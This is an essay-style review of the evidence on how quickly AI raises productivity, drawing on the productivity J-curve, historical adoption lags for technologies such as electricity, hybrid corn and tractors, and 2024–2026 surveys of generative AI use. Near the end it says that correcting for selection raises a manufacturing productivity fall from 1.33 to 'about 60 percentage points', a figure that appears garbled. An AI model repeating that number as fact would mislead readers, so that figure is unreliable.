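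Suppose that half the firms in an economy have finished rebuilding and the other half have just started. Measured productivity is 110 in the first half and 90 in the second, so the average is 100 and the technology seems to have had no effect. Counting the procedures raises the average to 103. This real gain does not appear in the statistics until the late starters catch up, so that part of the lag is an effect of measurement.

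These uncounted assets may be large. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that counting those related to computer hardware and software would raise the level of American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure. That difference accumulated over many years.

The J-curve explains only part of the delay. In the example, customers wait until the third year for more goods no matter how the accountants treat the procedures, and that wait is what matters for forecasting how soon a technology will change people's lives.

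The theory also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because firms could be investing heavily in ways nobody counts, or the technology could be of little use. In their 2019 chapter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations for the weak productivity growth of the time: exaggerated hopes, benefits missing from the statistics, gains that went to a few firms and were partly wasted in the fight over them, and the time needed to put new technology to work. They favoured the last. Telling it apart from exaggerated hopes requires separate evidence that firms are making the investment, and some researchers have since looked for a J-curve in firms that use AI.

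### Two other productivity booms

Electrification is a popular precedent for AI partly because its productivity gains, though delayed, were large. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman calls it a good choice because it helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity. But he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. One is the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which in his view radical new technologies did not drive. The other is the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early.

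If Krugman is right about the postwar boom, productivity can grow quickly for a long time without a new general-purpose technology. A surge after AI arrives could therefore have another cause. But postwar firms may still have been finding uses for electricity and the car. In that case, the boom was a late result of older inventions, and the effects of electrification lasted far beyond the 1920s.

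Firms invested in computers for decades before productivity growth sped up, and the faster growth lasted about ten years. The economist Robert Gordon regards those years as a one-off interruption of a long decline in productivity growth. Computers are therefore a counterexample to the idea, which electrification alone might suggest, that a long delay leads to a large and lasting gain. Both episodes bear on how large the gains from AI might be and how long they might last, but they are weak evidence about how long those gains will take to arrive. The size and duration of the gains matter if "decades" is supposed to describe a slow build-up to something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

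### Does AI show in the latest figures?

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1% a year between late 2019 and the middle of 2026, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is also 2.1%, so the recent rate is not unusual. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, sets aside the distortions of the pandemic and finds growth of about 2.2% a year since mid-2022.

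Productivity grew much faster in the latest quarter, the third of 2026. The bureau first estimated growth at an annual rate of 3.6%, then raised the figure to 4.9% in December, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Growth over the whole year was 2.4%. In manufacturing, where the surge of the 1920s took place, the first estimate of productivity growth for the quarter was only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

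Economists had been arguing about AI's role since February, when Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. The bureau had just revised American employment down by about 403,000 jobs while output kept growing strongly, so each worker must have been producing more. He put productivity growth in 2025 at roughly 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Imas recounts that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had been sceptical, agreed in March that AI might be contributing. But Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and thought a J-curve might or might not explain this (Fortune, 2026).

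Brynjolfsson's case, which relied partly on the last quarter of 2025, was weakened by later data. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that business productivity had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in that quarter. By September it had cut the estimate to 1.6% because output had grown more slowly than it first estimated. The upward revision in December 2026 supports his case, but a figure that can move by more than a percentage point in either direction is poor evidence for or against a new era.

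Strong growth also has other explanations. Building a data centre adds to output even if no one uses it productively. Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article republished by The Nightly. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* mentions immigration as another possible influence. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, which gives him a commercial interest in the answer but doesn't make him wrong.

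Productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in the 2010s to 2.2% since mid-2022, an increase of 0.7 points. Using the weights from growth accounting, AI would have to raise productivity by roughly an extra 7% a year across a tenth of the economy to produce all of that increase. This is conceivable, but the faster growth began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI probably had little to do with the start of the acceleration, even if it has contributed since.

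Total factor productivity also gives less support for a boom. In May 2026, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, compared recent figures with those of the 1990s and found no strong evidence yet of a lasting shift to faster growth. Output per hour had risen well, but total factor productivity had not. The same gap opened around 1996, and the full gains from the internet appeared in the data several years later (Bove 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*). Abdelrahman and Foerster are therefore cautiously optimistic. But heavy spending on equipment would also produce this gap by itself, because more capital per worker raises output per hour even when nobody is using it especially well.

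A breakdown of productivity growth by industry would be more informative than another strong quarter. In the late 1990s, as Crafts notes, growth came disproportionately from industries that used a lot of information technology, which is one reason to think that computers were behind it. If AI is behind the present growth, productivity should also be growing faster in the industries that use AI most.

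## Adoption data on many technologies and the causes of delay

Steam, electricity and computers are only three technologies, and historians study them because they turned out to matter. Economists have therefore collected data on many more. The main dataset, Cross-Country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT), covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over two centuries. It contains yearly figures such as telegrams sent, tractors in use and tons of steel made in a particular kind of furnace.

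*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used an early version of this dataset to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the average lag was 45 years, and lags were shorter for newer technologies.

### Working out when a technology arrived

Few countries recorded who made the first telephone call or bought the first lorry, so Comin and Hobijn worked backwards from later growth. In their model a technology is a stream of successive versions, and each new version helps more when a country has only a few of them. Use therefore climbs steeply at first and then settles into a steady trend. Leaving out a term for the cost of labour, their equation is

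log of use = the country's own level + log of national income + c × t + k × ln(t − T) + error,

where t is the year and T is the year of adoption. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The logarithmic term grows by k/(t − T) a year, so it adds ten times as much growth two years after adoption as it does twenty years after. If use is still climbing steeply once income is taken into account, the country must have started recently. The amount a country uses has no effect on the estimated date, because the first term absorbs it.

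In a 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn illustrate the method with steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American steamboat patent of 1788. The curves imply that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These dates are the starting points that best fit the later growth in each country's use of the ships, rather than records of a first ship. Robert Fulton's steamboat was already carrying passengers on the Hudson in 1807, so the American estimate is at least six years late, which is fairly close for an indirect method.

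The method often fails, though. Comin and Hobijn had enough data on 1,278 country-technology pairs and got usable estimates for 836. For 394 pairs, the equation put adoption more than ten years before the technology existed. In most of these cases, the data were too noisy to show the bend in the curve or began long after it. Some African countries had gone through civil war or decolonisation, and their curves bent the wrong way.

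Adoption lags also vary widely around the average. In the 2008 version, the mean lag was 47 years but the median was 35, because a few old technologies raise the mean. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18%. The old technologies that a new one resembles are therefore a better basis for forecasting its spread than the overall average.

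Much of the 45-year lag is also the time technologies took to spread from the countries that invented them to poorer ones. The United States and Britain had much shorter lags than the rest of the world. Comin and Hobijn had earlier found that the most important influences on how quickly a country adopted a technology were education and skills, the type of government, openness to trade and whether the country had already adopted the technology's predecessors.

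On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter. The rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology can't be the main reason for it. Comin and Hobijn point out that this trend can't continue forever. A lag that starts at 45 years and falls by 4.3 years a decade would reach zero after about a century.

### Early arrival and limited use

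A country counts as an adopter even if only a few people use the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore estimated both when a technology arrived and how intensively people went on to use it. They found an average adoption lag of 42 years across 25 technologies and 139 countries.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) |
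|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 |
| Oxygen furnaces for steel | 1950 | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

Adoption lags shrank everywhere, but they shrank fastest in the countries that had been slowest to adopt. Comin and Mestieri's regressions imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. For a technology invented in 1970, the lags were 12 and 16 years, so the gap fell from about four decades to four years.

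The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. Once income is taken into account, the same regressions imply that non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, and a technology from 1970 only about 26% as intensively. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's model attributes about three-quarters of this widening to differences in how technologies spread, and in the twentieth century mainly to differences in intensity. When a technology arrives is therefore a poor guide to when it will have large economic effects.

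In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the data to 31 technologies, including solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The average lag across these technologies was 41 years. They found that the gap in intensity of use was closing for the mobile networks. The newest, 4G, had a lag of two years, and developing economies appeared to use it 35% more intensively than advanced ones.

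These last results are less impressive than they look because the figures for mobile networks measure deployment rather than adoption. They count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. This probably also explains the surprising result on intensity, since a network that covers nearly everyone looks large relative to a small national income.

### The logistic curve

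Adoption lags end when a technology arrives. To describe what happens next, researchers often plot the share of potential users who have adopted it and fit a logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^−(a + b × t)).

K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt. The growth parameter b sets the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The curve is shaped like a stretched S and can be derived by assuming that a technology spreads from person to person, as an infection does. New adoptions then depend on how many people have the technology and how many still lack it, so growth is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end.

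The time the curve takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling depends only on b. At 10% there is one adopter for every nine people who will adopt later, and at 90% there are nine adopters for every one. The odds rise by a factor of 81 in between. Because the logarithm of the odds grows by b each year,

time from 10% to 90% = ln(81) / b ≈ 4.4 / b.

| Growth parameter | Doubling time while adopters are rare | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 90% |
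|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 a year | 4.6 years | 16 years | 29 years |
| 0.45 a year | 1.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |

Real technologies cover this range and more. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) collects earlier estimates in its first pages. A study of 265 innovations found that most took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, corresponding to growth parameters of about 0.3 to 0.15. Steam locomotives took 54 years. Hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years, depending on the region of the United States.

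The logistic curve is much better at describing a finished process than at predicting an unfinished one. If 2% of firms have adopted a technology, its percentage growth rate has fallen to 98% of the initial rate if the ceiling is 100% of firms, and to 90% if the ceiling is 20%. Ordinary survey noise would hide that difference, so the early data can't show whether the technology will reach every firm or only a fifth of them. The curve also describes only the number of adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how much of a technology people used in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, and found that its growth did not follow a logistic path.

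An S-shaped curve also doesn't show why a technology spread slowly. Adoption follows this curve when a technology spreads from user to user like an infection, but also when its price falls steadily. If a machine pays for itself only on farms above a certain size, and that size falls as the machine gets cheaper, a few very large farms buy first, the many mid-sized farms follow, and the smallest buy last. We need other evidence to distinguish between these explanations, and the best comes from American farms.

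### Neighbours and profits in the spread of hybrid corn

Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing inbred lines, gives higher yields, but farmers have to buy it every year instead of saving seed from their harvest. In 1943 the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published a study of its spread in two Iowa communities. Most of the farmers they interviewed had first heard of the seed from salesmen, but neighbours had done more to persuade them to plant it. Much of the delay therefore came after farmers knew the seed existed, while they waited to see it work on land like their own.

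These interviews are direct evidence about how people decided, but farmers were recalling choices they had made years before. Neighbours also share soil, weather and seed dealers, so they might well adopt at about the same time even if they never spoke.

The economist Zvi Griliches looked for an economic explanation. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957) fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each state and in smaller districts. The curve summarized adoption in each place with three numbers: when the seed began to spread, how fast it spread and the share at which it levelled off. Griliches (1960) noted that the S-shape appeared almost everywhere, and that combines, corn pickers and balers had spread in the same way.

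Griliches explained when each region began adopting hybrid corn by the profits seed companies could make there. A hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and they went first to places with a dense market for seed. He explained how quickly and how widely farmers adopted hybrids, at least in part, by how much they gained from switching. Where the gain per acre was large, nearly all farmers switched, and they did so quickly.

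Comparing places is a strong test because the basic invention and the country were the same throughout. It also shows that farmers who seem hesitant can simply have nothing suitable to buy. But it doesn't rule out learning from neighbours. Neighbours notice a large gain in yield more easily than a small one, so profit may have sped up adoption partly by making the benefit easier to see. Dixon (1980) reassessed the size of profit's role in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, using newer data and other measures of speed. Sutch writes in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that every graduate programme in economics teaches Griliches's article.

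Hybrid corn was easy to try because a farmer could plant a few acres of it, using the same fields and most of the same equipment, and go back to the old seed the next spring. In some states, the slowest part was developing a local version of the seed. After that, adoption took only 4 to 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

### Expertise in the old technology

Factories could not switch to electricity so easily. In *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, Atkeson and Kehoe model the historians' explanation. Manufacturers build up expertise in running plants of one design, and most of it is useless in a plant of a new design, so they hesitate to scrap the old plant even when the new design is better.

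Suppose an old design produces 100 units, and its owner's experience raises that by 30%, to 130. A new design produces 120, but nobody has experience with it yet. If experience adds 2% a year, an owner who switches will produce less than before for about four years. An owner whose experience with the old design adds only 10% makes 110 units and gains by switching at once.

In the version of *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* published in 2007, Atkeson and Kehoe used data on the life cycle of American manufacturing plants to set the speed of learning in their model. The model reproduced the main features of the transition after the Second Industrial Revolution, the wave of inventions that included electric power. According to an earlier report on the same model, these features were a long wait for productivity growth, the slow spread of new technology and continued investment in old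 technology.

The model's fit is weaker evidence than a comparison of states. Atkeson and Kehoe built the model to capture an explanation that historians had drawn from the same episode, so a good fit shows only that the explanation is consistent with the data. Other mechanisms, such as expensive power, might also fit.

In the model, another transition would be this slow only if people had a large stock of knowledge about the old technologies when the new one arrived. Without that knowledge, they would have little to lose by switching. A forty-year wait therefore depends on the starting conditions and is not inherent to general-purpose technologies. Two industries could adopt the same invention at very different speeds because one has more knowledge of the old technology to give up.

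### Tractors without frictions

Economists use the word "frictions" for things that stop people from acting at once on a profitable opportunity, such as ignorance, lack of credit or the cost of reorganising. The slow adoption of the tractor used to look like a good example. American farmers had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, when tractors were already on sale, and still had about 3 million in 1960. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one and had not.

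Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether the delay needed any friction to explain it. In their model, farmers rent everything and choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land afresh each year. They never have to learn anything, borrow money or reorganise. Simplified, a farmer hires a tractor when

extra cost of the tractor over horses < wage × hours of labour saved.

If a tractor costs $200 a year more than a team of horses and saves 500 hours of work a year, it saves money once wages exceed 40 cents an hour. A farmer can therefore ignore tractors when wages are 25 cents an hour and rent one when they reach 50 cents, without having learned anything new about tractors.

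Better quality and, later, higher farm wages favoured tractors over horses. The price of an average tractor hardly changed after 1920, but its quality had more than doubled by 1955 on Manuelli and Seshadri's index. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, so low wages slowed the switch to tractors in the 1930s, and rising wages in the 1940s led farmers to replace the remaining horses.

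Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely matched the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including the slow start. Manuelli and Seshadri then changed one thing at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few in every decade. Holding the price of horses constant made hardly any difference.

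The model's fit is a little less surprising than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from how the mix actually changed. They also adjusted farm productivity every year so that total output matched the actual figure. That left the path between the two end dates to test. They smoothed prices and wages over five years, which they say partly stands in for the cost of adjusting. Horses also disappeared too quickly after 1940 in the model, as one would expect if some real farmers were slower to change than those in the model.

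A larger limitation is that the model takes the tractor's improvement as given. It shows that farmers may have had good reasons to wait for a better tractor, but not why that tractor took so long to arrive. Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* offers a partial explanation. Early tractors could do only a few jobs, and they spread quickly among farmers who needed those jobs done. Other farmers had to wait for manufacturers to develop a more general design, so on this account much of the delay came from engineering.

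Still, the study makes it much harder to infer from slow adoption that a friction caused the delay. Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that prices and quality also explain other cases. Diesel locomotives first ran in the United States in 1924 but spread in the 1940s and 1950s, after they had improved and wages had risen. Nuclear power supplied less than 4% of American electricity in 1971 and about 20% by 1990, following the rise in oil prices. Its share then stopped growing, as oil became cheap again and waste remained expensive to store.

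### Why the cause of a delay matters

Economists have proposed many causes of delay besides learning, local profits, old expertise and quality. The table lists the main ones and what would plausibly shorten each delay.

| Cause of delay | What would shorten it |
|---|---|
| People don't know whether the technology works for them | Trials that they can watch, and neighbours who use it |
| It doesn't pay under local conditions | Higher wages, or a version adapted to the place |
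| It is still crude or expensive | Faster improvement by its makers |
| Plants, skills and routines suit the old technology | Old equipment wearing out, or new firms that never had it |
| It needs things that others must supply, such as roads or power lines | Coordinated investment |
| Those who would lose by it can block it | Competition, compensation or a change in the law |
| It comes only in units too large for small users | Rental markets and credit |

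Faster improvement of the product itself is only one of these remedies. Suppose a new machine starts out half as good as the old one for its price, nobody buys it until it matches the old one, and a buyer then needs ten years to reorganise. If the machine improves by 5% a year, it takes about 14 years to match the old one, so the full benefit arrives after about 24 years. If it improves by 20% a year, it takes about 4 years, and the full benefit arrives after about 14. Quadrupling the rate of improvement therefore cuts the total delay by only about two-fifths. If quality had caused the whole delay, the cut would have been almost three-quarters.

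Adding up the stages in this way assumes they are separate, and often they aren't. A better machine may need less reorganisation. A general-purpose tractor, for example, let a farmer get rid of the horses instead of keeping both. A better machine may also justify a faster and more disruptive reorganisation.

Fast improvement can itself delay adoption. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, tractor owners lose money when better tractors are about to appear, because their old ones will be worth less. If a machine costs $1,000 today and an equally good one will cost $800 next year, its owner has to recover $200 from one year's use, on top of wear and interest. A buyer who expects this may sensibly wait. Renting reduces the user's risk, but the rental price still has to cover the loss.

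An average lag from CHAT combines all these causes of delay, such as the time engineers took to improve steamships, the time poor countries took to build ports, and the time merchants took to trust the ships. A forecaster who applies that average to a new technology assumes that each cause will account for about the same share of the delay.

### Successful technologies and chosen dates

Averages also depend on which technologies are in the data. From the 104 in CHAT, Comin and Mestieri chose 25 major ones with broad coverage of rich and poor countries and data from the early stages of adoption. They say they treat these 25 as representative of all technologies invented in the period, which is hard to believe. Governments count telephones and tractors in 139 countries because those technologies succeeded, and nobody keeps such figures for failed ones like airships.

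Leaving out failures makes success look more certain than it was. The effect on speed is less clear, because the sample omits both slow and fast cases. A technology that stalled would have a very long lag, or none that anyone could calculate, so leaving it out makes diffusion look faster. But small inventions that spread within a few years and caused no great upheaval are also missing, and including them would lower the average lag. A forecaster can use the sample to estimate roughly how long successful, important technologies took to arrive, but not how likely a new technology is to become one of them.

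Comin and Hobijn's figures exaggerate how much adoption lags have shortened, because they end in 2003. A technology that they date from 1983 can't have a lag of more than 20 years in their data, and a country that adopted it after 30 years would be missing from the average. The exaggeration is probably too small to explain a fall from more than a century to about a decade.

The measured lag depends on the starting date, as it did for electricity and computers. Comin and Hobijn date the mobile phone from a single call on a portable handset in 1973. For the internet they use 1983, when its present communication rules took effect, although computers had exchanged messages over its forerunner since 1969. Counting from 1969 would raise Comin and Mestieri's average lag for the internet from 6 years to 20.

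The lags that Fink and colleagues report depend on the starting date they choose for each technology. They date 2G, 3G and 4G from commercial launch, but their lag for the mobile phone includes the years of development before launch. This alone makes the later networks look quicker. They date solar power from a silicon cell made in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and get average lags of 56 and 37 years. The lag for electric cars would exceed a century if counted from the cars people drove before 1900, and would be a few years if counted from the first cars with modern batteries. Neither solar power nor electric cars fit the trend towards shorter lags. Both had been known for a long time but had to become much cheaper before many people wanted them.

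Lags have shortened too much and too consistently for these problems to explain the trend away, but a new technology won't necessarily match the 45-year average. Which of these causes of delay AI will face matters more than how long past technologies took on average.

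## Surveys and usage records of AI adoption

Surveys of the people and firms that use AI measure its diffusion directly, so they are informative even if AI doesn't resemble earlier technologies such as the tractor. But they cover only about four years and describe only how people used the systems available at the time. Whether AI appears to be spreading fast also depends heavily on what researchers count.

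### The figures from 2024

In slides presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but only for 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which implies that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive:

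gain in productivity = share of work hours assisted × 0.25.

On this arithmetic, two adults in five can be using a technology while it barely registers in national output.

The figures come from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which is based on a series of surveys by three economists who first asked about AI in August 2024, eight months before the essay appeared. The 40% refers to people aged 18 to 64. Among those with jobs, 28% used generative AI at work, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

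Bick and colleagues have since raised their estimates for late 2024. In a June 2025 draft, they reported that nearly 40% of working-age adults were using generative AI and that it assisted 1 to 5% of work hours. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, raised those figures to 45% and 1 to 7%. The earlier estimate of 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours is therefore probably too low even for late 2024.

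### Growth since then

The same three economists now publish quarterly figures, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises them. The table combines these figures with Gallup's polls of employees and the Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

| Measure, United States | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI for anything | 44.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 61.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
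| Employed adults who use it for their job | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 12% (autumn 2025) | 16% (August 2026) |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
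| Work hours saved by it | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Firms that use AI | 18% (end of 2025) | About 25% (reported in December 2026) |

Every measure has risen, but the levels of use differ widely. Most working-age adults now use generative AI for something. Averaged over all workers, though, they spend 6.3% of their work time using it, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and save a little under one hour.

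Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks use at work, shows the same spread within a single poll. In August 2026, 53% of employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The 53%, which includes people who use AI only a few times a year, is up from 2023, when 21% of employees used it at least occasionally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

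Daily use at work rose only from 15% to 16% between the second quarter of 2026 and August. The share of US adults who used AI at least six days a week rose much more, from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Those figures come from a poll by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos. They include private use, which may have grown faster than use at work. A jump that large within half a year could also be partly noise, and it would be more convincing if another pollster had found it too.

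### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys of AI use at work can give very different results even when taken at about the same time. In autumn 2025, nearly half of employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs at 41%. The Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025 put it at one in four, according to The Washington Times (2026). Part of the gap arises because Gallup asks about AI in general, while the other two ask only about generative AI. The surveys also recruit people differently. Bick and colleagues use a paid online panel, which they weight to match the population and have checked against government surveys, but people who answer online questionnaires for money may still be quicker than others to try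 a chatbot.

The figures for firms are lower still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. According to *Fortune*, the share had reached a quarter by December 2026, and more than 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Adoption rates can differ widely between surveys of firms and surveys of workers without either survey being wrong, because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. If one firm has 91 employees, nine others have one each, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it but up to 91% of workers may be using it. Employees can also use a chatbot their employer hasn't bought. Allen found that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, but the Census Bureau then changed its method, so later figures aren't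 directly comparable.

Many people who count as AI users hardly use it. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of those who said they used AI at work had not used it in the previous week, and only 24% had used it every day.

### The personal computer and the internet at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared AI with earlier technologies at the same age, counting each from its first mass-market product. Nearly 40% of working-age adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three, the earliest point with data.

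Adoption speeds are closer at work. In their 2025 draft, the economists found that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer, but after raising their estimates, they found that it had spread faster. So a revision to one survey can change the historical comparison.

AI's spread would look slower if it were measured from 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to a large language model, instead of from ChatGPT's release in 2022. More seriously, the first computer buyers had to pay for an expensive machine, while people who tried ChatGPT already owned a phone or laptop. The comparison with computers is therefore better evidence of quick access than of quick changes in how people work, because a headcount counts an office worker who spent all day at a computer the same as someone who uses a chatbot once a week.

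### Many tasks, but few of them done mostly with AI

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers for their occupation and showed them its ten most important tasks, taken from a government database. The workers marked the tasks they did and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. The economists ran this survey four times between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people each time, including some without jobs.

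AI adoption has been described as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. No task had more than 70% of workers using AI for it. The St. Louis Fed's summary *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) adds that, for fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half of the workers who did the task used AI for it. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ a lot in whether they use AI, even though they can all get the same products.

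Forecasts based only on what AI can do miss much of the difference in who adopts it. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explained between 5 and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score used. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, possibly because of rules about data or limited technical skills. People with a lot of autonomy in their work used it more.

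The economists also found signs that people who use AI for one task go on to use it for others. Experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, and workers whose jobs included tasks well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. One explanation is that people have to learn to use AI only once and can then apply it to other tasks. If so, people will use AI more even if the models don't improve. But people who like new tools would also tend to have more experience with AI and use it more widely, so the pattern doesn't prove that learning is the cause.

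Records of conversations from AI companies cover far more exchanges than any survey, but they are worse at showing which workers use AI for which tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each supplied data for studies that sort chats into work tasks. Bick and colleagues compared the three with their own survey and found that no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. Whoever classifies a chat usually can't see the user's job, so a lawyer's edits to a contract may be classified as editing written material, when labour statistics would count them as drafting a legal document. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were put in the editing category, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list it as a task. The records also leave out people who don't use AI, so they can't give an adoption rate.

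### Time saved, pay and profit

The benefits are even more concentrated than the use. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, of whom 20,275 were working. Of these workers, 55% did not use AI at least once a month, while a third said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. An average of one hour a week therefore describes almost no one well, and for a small group, by their own account, AI has already changed the working week.

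If workers turned all the time they save with AI into extra output, the increase in time saved since late 2024 would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, roughly half of the recent acceleration in American productivity. But workers are guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may spend the time they save on breaks or on checking the AI's work, so pay records and company accounts provide a stricter test.

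In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested whether using chatbots changed workers' pay and hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to chatbots, such as accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared how pay changed for workers who took up chatbots with how it changed over the same period for those who didn't. They also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers whose employers did not, because workers keen to use chatbots might have been getting larger raises anyway.

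The Danish study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. These findings are compatible because if an employer passed on a quarter of a 3% gain, pay would rise by 0.75%, which is too little for the study to distinguish from zero. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large early effect on Danish pay, but weaker evidence that chatbots did nothing for productivity. It ends in 2024, before most workers had access to AI that could carry out long tasks by itself.

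Company profits support the same conclusion. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. That share was flat even though more firms were using AI. The figure is self-reported and includes even small effects.

Profits may be flat because firms are still in the dip of the productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson looked for this dip in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census data on tens of thousands of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI saw productivity fall by 1.33 percentage points in the short run. Correcting for the fact that firms expecting to benefit are more likely to adopt raised the estimated fall to about 60 percentage points. Productivity fell most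 at older firms. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, provided they survived.

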